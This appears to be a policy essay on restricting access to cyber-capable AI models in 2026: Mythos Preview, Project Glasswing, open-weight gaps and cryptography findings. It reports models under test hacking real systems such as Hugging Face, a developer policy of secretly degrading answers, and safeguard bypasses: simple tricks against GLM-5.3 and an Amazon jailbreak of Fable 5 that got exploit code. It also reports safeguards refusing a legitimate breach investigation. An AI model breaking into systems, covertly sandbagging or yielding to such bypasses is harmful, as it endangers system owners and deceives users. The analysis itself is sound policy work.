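| ExploitGym: 898 known flaws, with standard defenses switched off | 157 exploited as intended | 15 by Claude Opus 4.6 |
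| AISI's 32-step attack, earlier version | Finished 3 of 10 times, averaging 22 steps | Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps |
| AISI's 32-step attack, newer version | Finished 6 of 10 times | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 times |

AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks with no defenders watching, and did not penalize it for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and that nobody yet knew whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This is only mildly reassuring, because many schools, hospitals and small companies have weakly defended networks.

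The most useful outside review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploitation and put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded in May across 21 notable organizations was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them. The security company AISLE said even some small open models could recognize several of Anthropic's showcase flaws, although recognizing a known flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four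 false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software that other AI tools had already scanned.

This distinction matters for premise 1, because the harm to count is what attackers could do with Mythos Preview that they couldn't already do with public models. Attackers have to exploit flaws as well as find them, and Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting them. If its only advantage had been in finding flaws, withholding it might have prevented very little.

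Skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its launch caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI replies that some of these comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum. The launch also wasn't much of a test of unrestricted access, since OpenAI limited the release of its specialized security version, as Leicht notes. The test results measure ability, and estimating how much harm would follow from it takes judgment. Epoch AI judges that if such models became widely available, organizations would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks, which seems reasonable.

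### Biological weapons

Biology could provide a stronger reason for caution, because a software company can often send out a fix within days, while a vaccine takes much longer. But the danger is harder to measure. Researchers can run an exploit on an isolated computer to see whether it works. They can't responsibly do the same with a pathogen, so they have to rely on weaker substitutes, such as tests of what a model knows.

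Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the risk of bioweapons gives little reason to restrict AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that the risk is real but point out that information about bioweapons is already widely available online. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that an attacker also needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. Governments can make these harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology products, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

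These obstacles make it much less likely that one untrained person could carry out a biological attack than a cyberattack. They help less against a trained biologist who has a laboratory and lacks only good advice. Because the possible death toll is so large, even a small increase in risk could justify blocking dangerous biological help for the general public, but it wouldn't justify withholding the rest of the model if the developer can reliably block that help.

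### The argument that restriction is the greater danger

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first dismissed Anthropic's approach. In April he accused the company of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to threatening people with a bomb and then selling them a shelter for $100 million. He also suggested that some people in technology use safety to justify limiting AI to fewer people, and said OpenAI would lean toward broader releases.

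Altman had a point about incentives, since a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises it. But the warning can still be true, and OpenAI soon acted as if it were. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that in September OpenAI planned to give only a handful of partners access to the full hacking abilities of its next model.

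Howard opposes restriction because he argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, anyone who wants to compete will need full access to the best models. Rich organizations will train their own, and others will use theft, bribery or blackmail. People who crave power will look for jobs at the companies and government departments that control the models. Access will go to those with the most money or the fewest scruples, and he thinks they could become more powerful than any state. Large differences in power have historically led to violence and subjugation, so on this view, people should fear restriction more if they expect AI to become more powerful.

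Howard himself compares access to AI with voting. Enlightenment thinkers asked what would happen if everyone could vote, and he asks what would happen if everyone had the full power of AI. He expects most people to use it to create things and protect one another. He cites research on "elite panic", the tendency of elites to assume wrongly that ordinary people will behave badly in a disaster.

Howard's optimism about the well-meaning majority is a good answer to someone who distrusts the public in general, but the case for restriction holds even if only ten in a million users are attackers. His optimism is most convincing for harms that develop slowly enough for that majority to respond. The imbalance he fears would also take time to develop, so his argument is strong against a restriction of many years and much weaker against one of a few months.

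Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a handful of companies now decide who may work with the most advanced AI. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly worsen a model's answers when users seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed it was entitled to make that decision. He still takes the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously and doesn't want openness regardless of them.

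Konwinski also thinks secrecy makes AI less safe. Medicine and aviation improved because many people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes, and he wants the same for AI. He proposes a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share advanced models and computing power. A developer could still keep a dangerous model from the general public, since the commons could vet its members, but the developer could not choose all of its own critics.

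### Resilience instead of scarcity

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to focus on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people or organizations can obtain powerful AI.

Part of their objection is that scarcity won't last. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and the cost of matching a given model keeps falling. In their essay after Mythos Preview, Kapoor and Narayanan say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government determined to keep capabilities scarce would have to restrict open weights, then access to hosted models, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers between countries.

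They also think scarcity makes society brittle. If everyone's safety depends on a model staying secret, one leak or one cheaper training method can remove the protection all at once. If everyone relies on the same few models, attackers can exploit one weakness everywhere, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And when only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only their researchers get the deep access that safety work requires.

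Their best historical example is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of inputs to see which ones crash it. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Attackers used them, but defenders had better access to their own systems and gained more. Carlini and colleagues use the same example and also expect defenders to benefit most from AI eventually, but they are more worried about the period before that happens.

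The example is weaker for that early period. A fuzzer only finds crashes, and turning a crash into an attack still takes human skill, whereas Mythos Preview can often do both. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful too, with 15-year-olds able to bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They accept that AI could upset the balance between attackers and defenders again, and that restricting access might help in the short run. They therefore disagree with Anthropic less than it first appears. Like Anthropic, they want defenders to use AI to repair software, but they think restriction can give defenders a few months at most, and that governments should use that time to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small agencies defend themselves.

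But someone has to do the work of building resilience, and they admit that the United States government has done little of it so far. They suspect that restricting AI companies appeals to politicians partly because it is easier than coordinating thousands of institutions. If nobody uses the delay to prepare, restriction only postpones the damage, though immediate release would bring it sooner. A short restriction still looks better than none, unless politicians treat it as a substitute for resilience, which is a realistic worry.

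### Harm from the developer's own systems

It now looks like developing a model can cause harm, because testing counts as use. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. These incidents seem to contradict Howard's 2023 argument that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does no harm until someone uses it.

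Limits on outside users do not prevent such accidents, and could make them somewhat more likely if a developer responds to the danger by using a model internally for longer before outsiders can examine it. A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous to release also needs strict controls on its own staff and test computers.

### Who pays for restriction

Foreign governments quickly noticed that Anthropic's named partners were American organizations. IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos*, from an Indian defense institute, describes unequal access and urges India to update or replace its old systems. Prakash (2026) wrote *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype* while India was seeking fair access to the model. He thinks relying on a proprietary model for national security is itself an unacceptable risk, and that open-source resources might be safer. Leicht adds that intelligence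 agencies have a reason to keep access narrow, because they may want to exploit flaws before everyone else can fix them.

Excluded countries still get some of the benefit. When a partner repairs a flaw in a web browser, a hospital in Delhi that installs the update is safer too. But partners are unlikely to check software that a state government or a local bank wrote for itself, so an excluded country loses most where it relies on systems that few others use.

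Small companies face a similar problem, and they have less money to deal with it. Willison (2026) relays an argument by the writer Drew Breunig, who noticed that AISI got better results the more it spent on running the model. If that continues, a company can protect a system only by spending more on finding its flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. A large bank could easily afford a search like the one on OpenBSD, but many small firms couldn't. Ending the restriction would not fully solve this because, as Leicht points out, each additional customer uses scarce computing power. He also expects restriction to slow innovation, because start-ups lose the chance to discover uses that the developer never thought of.

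Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after code that much larger organizations depend on. Anthropic promised $4 million to open-source security groups. It also has people check the most serious reports before sending them, so maintainers don't receive more than they can handle. But a maintainer without access can't use the model to check a fix or search for related flaws, and has to wait for someone else to do it.

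When a developer restricts a model, independent researchers lose the chance to check the claims that justify the restriction. Outside testers such as AISI could examine Mythos Preview only because Anthropic let them. Schneier (2026), in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, argues that decisions about releasing such models are not one company's responsibility alone. He suggests that developers share as much data and information as possible even if they keep the model restricted, which would be fairly easy to do. Without something like this, there is good reason to worry that limits on access will concentrate control over AI, as the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns.

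Safeguards on public models can also stop defenders during an emergency. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it gave records of the attack to commercial models, which refused to analyze them because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. A trusted access scheme would have helped only if the company had joined beforehand. Stricter safeguards could make this problem more common. In one test reported by Forlini, OpenAI's Astra refused 91.5% of inappropriate hacking requests, against 59% for an earlier model, but OpenAI acknowledged that Astra might also refuse legitimate ones.

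Most of these harms grow the longer a restriction lasts. A researcher can wait two months without losing much, but a two-year wait could end a project, and a country could spend those years dependent on someone else's decisions. Meanwhile, the benefit of restricting access shrinks as attackers find substitutes. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

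## How much time a restriction buys, and how it is used

In April 2026, Anthropic gave chosen defenders a head start by limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview. In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, released an open-weight model called GLM-5.3. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with hacking skills similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". By that account, the head start lasted only about four months, and the defenders found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them.

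### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

A capability spreads largely because it gets cheaper to reproduce. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. Part of the fall came from better chips, as the computing a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Better methods contributed more, halving the computing needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months.

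Pilz and colleagues combine the two causes in one formula:

performance = f(h(money spent on training))

Here h converts money into computing operations, and f converts operations into performance. As both functions improve over time, a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A fixed budget also buys a better model, so the richest developers move further ahead (the performance effect).

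Together, the two rates mean that the cost of a given result falls by a factor of about 3.6 each year, close to what happened with the photograph program. If the same rates held for language models, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $28 million a year later, $8 million after two years and $2 million after three. The rates come from image recognition before 2023, so these figures are only a rough guide to how fast the cost would fall.

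The leaders can use their better models for defense, for example by finding flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well where attackers have a natural advantage. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. The leaders' advantage also shrinks as a technology nears the best performance possible. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little to gain by spending more.

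In the simplest version of this account, a capability reaches rich developers first, then mid-sized companies, and finally individuals. Open weights merge the last two steps, because once a company publishes a capable model, individuals have it too, and attackers don't need to pay to train their own. How long a restriction lasts therefore depends on the fastest developer willing to publish, which could be well ahead of the typical developer.

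### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", a period that begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do and ends when that capability is widely available. Toner argues that defenders should use this time to make society harder to hurt.

Toner distinguishes two policy goals. A government may want to track the most advanced systems, which need huge computing clusters that it can find and monitor. Or it may want to keep a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from criminals. That capability gets easier to obtain every year, however expensive it was at first. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching large enrichment plants and end up watching anyone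 with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay on government intervention notes that efforts to limit nuclear weapons have needed an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. A permanent ban on a fixed AI capability would probably take more effort and work less well.

Toner does favor modest delays, such as the usual gap between a closed model and an open equivalent. But researchers can also lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangers earlier. This option is underrated, because it doesn't require anyone to go without a model. A hospital that learns in January what attackers will be able to do in December can start preparing at once, even if it has no access to the model they will use.

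Forecasting matters most for biology, where defenses take longest to build. Toner thought that AI's ability to help novices create known pathogens was already foreseeable, so the buffer period for preparing against that danger had begun. She suggested screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Some of these would take years, and no recent measurement suggests that restricting a model provides that much time.

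Toner admits that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast or if several dangers arrive together. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) is compatible with Toner's argument because it treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do.

### How far behind open models are

In 2026, several groups tried to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The UK institute AISI tested models on hacking tasks and simulated attacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI summarizes its comparisons of hacking and general ability. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open model's score and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first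 reached it.

| Source | What it compares | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | General ability, public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | General ability, private questions | 8 to 10 months |
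| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The gap is probably wider on private questions because developers can't train for them, even by accident. The measured gap also depends on the index. Raschka used an index designed for comparisons over time and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, had matched Claude Fable 5.1 after 64 days. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that on another index from the same testing company, Kimi scored slightly above Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. So the general gap may be anywhere from almost nothing to ten months, depending on the test.

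The first two rows are the most relevant to a restriction on hacking, and they suggest a gap of roughly four to seven months. Neither fully establishes when open models caught up with Mythos Preview. AISI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's big jump. CAISI, the US government's testing center, found that GLM-5.2 was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

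Epoch AI's figure of six or seven months does cover GLM-5.3. Six or seven months before the model's release in August was early 2026, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. If the gap is instead counted from October, when Epoch AI published the comparison, it reaches back to around Mythos Preview's launch. Fasano and colleagues may therefore have been somewhat early in declaring that equivalent models had arrived, and Anthropic sells a competing product. But GLM-5.3 could already build complete attacks on its own, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the team's simulated tests.

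This happened sooner than Anthropic had expected. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) repeated its earlier forecast of 6 to 12 months, this time for many other companies to have models of this class, which means between December 2026 and June 2027. That forecast could still come true, since one Chinese model in August doesn't mean that many companies have them. But the date of the first open model matters more for planning, because attackers need only one such model.

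Open models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model that performed less well. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. For some attacks, the extra attempts might make up for using a model that is a few months behind.

### Attempts to lengthen the gap

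Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to attackers before it published the weights on 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking data from the model's training text and training exercises but kept its general coding skills. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

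The filtering worked a little. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on general coding skill. V4.1-Flash, an open model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test, so attackers could download that instead. Moonshot still deserves some credit for accepting a lower score to reduce misuse. If every open developer did the same, the gap would probably grow modestly.

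Governments can pressure developers that won't restrict access voluntarily. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The rules, which AsiaOne describes as a draft open for comment, could delay the foreign release of some Chinese models, depending on how officials apply them to general models that are also good at hacking.

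The United States has tried to slow Chinese developers by limiting their computing power. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced Nvidia chips by renting time in data centers abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*, November 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this rented access entirely.

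Less frequent open releases could noticeably lengthen open models' lag. After each open release, the lag tends to grow until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December. If Moonshot were the only open developer and released a model every twelve months instead of every six, the average lag would be about three months longer.

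Some of Moonshot's competitors are American, however. Raschka found that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo trailed the closed frontier by 177 days. So even if the rule stopped every Chinese developer from publishing, the general gap would be about six months by this measure, not several years. The rule also can't withdraw GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. In Toner's terms, chip controls are a reasonable way to limit who reaches the frontier, but they are poor at containing a capability that people can already download.

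### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic says that by 22 May, it and about fifty partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in important software. The internet company Cloudflare found 400 such flaws in its own systems. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

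Anthropic published no total for how many flaws its partners had repaired, but it did publish figures for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. These are the counts for serious flaws, meaning those of high or critical severity:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported them | 6,202 |
| People had checked the report | 1,752 |
| People had confirmed a serious flaw | 1,094 |
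| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had released a fix | 75 |

The 530 include 175 reports that maintainers had asked to receive without a prior check. Only 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported were fixed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, looked at flaws of every severity and found that 97 of the 1,596 reported to 281 projects were fixed, or about 6%.

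The security expert Bruce Schneier said in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. His complaint about the missing details is fair, since outsiders can't check most of the 10,000 flaws. But the low number of fixes has a fairly ordinary explanation. The software industry usually allows 90 days between reporting a flaw and publishing it, and much of that time remained in late May. Anthropic also missed some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them.

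But the low number also reflects a shortage of people. For each flaw, someone has to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. A maintainer then has to design a repair that doesn't break anything else. Many maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's average of two weeks per serious fix probably understates the time needed, because it excludes flaws that hadn't been fixed yet, and those are likely to be harder.

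Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's software and proposes repairs. In the three weeks after its launch, customers used it with a publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that many organizations could have done much of this work without waiting for access to Mythos Preview.

A published fix can help attackers until it reaches users. Developers of open-source software often publish a fix in the source code before they send it to users, and anyone who reads it can work out what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. If a user just loaded a web page, an attacker could have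 read their files and stolen their saved passwords. Defenders who publish hundreds of extra fixes therefore also need to deliver them to users much faster.

Premise 2, that people use the waiting time to prepare, was partly true here. Carothers thinks autocrats fail to build institutions because they don't want to, whereas Anthropic and its partners clearly wanted to repair software and started at once. But Anthropic could control only who had the model. Most repairs depended on volunteers and on companies outside the program, and restricting access did not give them more working hours. In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes to users. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced tools.

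### An example with numbers

A simple calculation can show how much a few months are worth. Suppose defenders know of 3,900 serious flaws, about the number that Anthropic expected its open-source scan to confirm eventually. Suppose too that they learn of all of them on the first day, and that each month they repair a fixed share, r, of the flaws still open. If rivals catch up after L months, the share still open is:

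(1 − r)^L

The table shows the result for three repair rates and for leads of four, seven and twelve months. AISI measured a range of four to seven months, and twelve months is the longest lead in Anthropic's forecast.

| Repaired each month | Open after 4 months | Open after 7 months | Open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% (2,559 flaws) | 48% (1,865) | 28% (1,101) |
| 25% | 32% (1,234) | 13% (521) | 3% (124) |
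| 50% | 6% (244) | 1% (30) | Almost none |

If defenders repair 10% of the remaining flaws each month, about two-thirds will still be open after four months. Three more months of restriction would bring this down to 48%. Raising the repair rate to 25% would leave 32% open after the original four months, a level that would take about eleven months to reach at the slower rate. So a developer that can either extend a restriction for three months or pay for many more repairs should probably pay for the repairs, which also don't delay anyone's access to the model.

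The true rate at which flaws are fixed is hard to work out from the May figures because Anthropic reported the flaws on many different days. The 14% fixed by then would fit a rate of roughly 10% to 25% a month, but this is only a guess.

The model is too optimistic in some ways. Users have to install a fix before it protects them. If they take a month to do so, then at a repair rate of 25% the share of flaws still exposed after four months rises from 32% to 42%. Maintainers may also be able to fix only a certain number of flaws each month, however many they receive. With a limit of 300 a month, 2,700 of the 3,900 flaws would still be open after four months.

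It is too pessimistic in another way, because attackers with a new model wouldn't find every flaw that defenders know about. If they rediscovered half, they could use about 617 of the 1,234 open flaws in the middle row, which is still plenty, since an attacker may need only one. Defenders should therefore start with the most dangerous flaws and the most widely used software, which would make a short lead more valuable than it looks from these percentages.

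### The safeguards before Fable 5

Anthropic also used the time to build safeguards so that it could offer the same kind of model to the public. On 22 May it said that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse, and on 2 June it said that it still had not developed them. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* quotes the company as saying that its safeguards "are now robust enough for a general release".

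When Fable 5 receives a risky request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Anthropic tested these safeguards with its own staff and with outsiders who tried to break them. It deliberately set the safeguards to catch too much at first, so some harmless scientific and security questions also went to the weaker model. Approved defenders received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed.

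This is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer using a delay to prepare for wider access. The public got a model of this class about two months after the restriction began, though without its full hacking ability. Fasano and colleagues later reported that the simple tricks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude models with safeguards. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic ran the test and chose the tricks.

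The timing is harder to explain, because safeguards that did not exist on 2 June were good enough on 9 June. The work may have been almost finished by 2 June, with only the final tests left. But Anthropic had not published a standard that the safeguards had to meet, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had passed a test or the company had become more willing to accept the risk. A developer under commercial pressure could declare its preparations complete too early, whereas the usual worry is about rulers who never declare theirs complete.

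### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Project Glasswing has no natural end point, since programmers will keep writing flawed software. A restriction that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 has a much clearer one. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that, while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and kept their methods secret.

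The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and Britain's cybersecurity agency saw no immediate threat either. The agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use (The Record, December 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...*).

The US government has already adopted a replacement, the post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods meant to resist future quantum computers. The companies say the new weaknesses don't affect these standards. Defenders therefore know they have to switch, and anyone can check whether a particular website or bank has done so. No such fix was possible for GPT-2, as the EFF objected. Anthropic and OpenAI both now plan to switch in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended, and the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks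 to speed up their switch.

Publishing the methods would do much less harm once every system had switched, but most systems belong to neither company, and old equipment can stay in use for many years. Waiting for everyone to switch could delay publication almost indefinitely, so it would be better to name in advance the systems that have to switch first. Switching also may not protect messages that have already been sent. If the weaknesses allow someone to read encrypted messages, an attacker who records messages today may be able to read them later, even if the sender has changed standards by then.

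The secret may not last until the switch is finished. Two companies made discoveries of this kind separately, so a third could too, and it now knows there is something to find. The end of June 2027 is just under seven months after the announcement, which is about as long as the longer estimates of the open-weight gap in hacking. The comparison is loose because those estimates start from released models, while these discoveries came from unreleased ones. This difference probably gives defenders some extra time, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

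The post-quantum standards may not stay safe either. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of these standards, and one describes a new attack that would need a quantum computer. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers, concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack doesn't break the US standards. The panel expects the attack to improve but still recommends switching to the post-quantum standards.

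Anthropic published the lattice results and withheld the others, which seems sensible. Cryptographers need to examine attacks on the new standards before the internet depends on them, whereas details of a weakness in current systems would help attackers immediately. Governments may want to restrict the research as well as the results. According to *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (Digg, December 2026), the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. In a joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

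In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Her argument is persuasive, because if a pause stopped the people who are willing to warn defenders, a foreign lab could still find the same weaknesses and keep quiet about them.

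## Who got access in 2026, and who decided

In April 2026 Anthropic alone decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of June the US government had forced two newer Anthropic models off the market for more than two weeks, and was approving OpenAI's first customers for GPT-5.6 one at a time. Ordinary users still got versions of these models with safeguards fairly quickly. Versions with fewer safeguards remained limited to vetted organizations, which the government now helped choose.

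### Anthropic chooses the defenders

Anthropic started with about 50 partners. On 2 June it announced that it was adding about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, many in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and health care. It chose them largely by how much damage an attack on their software could do. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

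This is a sensible way to hand out scarce places, because fixing a widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But it leaves out small organizations almost by design. The 200 places covered at most about one in a thousand of the organizations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic thought would need such tools.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security firm with the model might find flaws that its competitors couldn't, so Anthropic's choices could affect which firms did well. OpenAI similarly gave vetted researchers a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards. Axios points out that this arrangement also benefits the developers commercially, since they can sell hacking ability to approved customers while keeping it from criminals.

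In April, partners had a model that nobody else could use. On 9 June, the developer released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of partners. Both used the same underlying model, but partners could do more with it. Unlike a delay, which ends when everyone else gets the model, this difference in permissions can continue for as long as the developer likes.

### The directive of 12 June

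Fable 5 stayed public for three days. On Friday 12 June the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States as well as people abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using.

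Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave weaker models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic named could write the same demonstration.

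If that is right, closing Fable 5 kept almost nothing from attackers. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the bypass, and officials probably had to act before anyone had finished these comparisons. A pause of a few days to find out whether the bypass unlocked anything worse seems defensible, but the eighteen-day closure is harder to justify.

Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem, because a ban by nationality would not have stopped American criminals from using the same trick. The ban became a general shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationalities.

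The government did signal what would end the ban. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI and crypto czar, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system meant to detect and block misuse. The company says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did judge the old safeguards that strong, it is difficult to see why the shutdown had to last so long.

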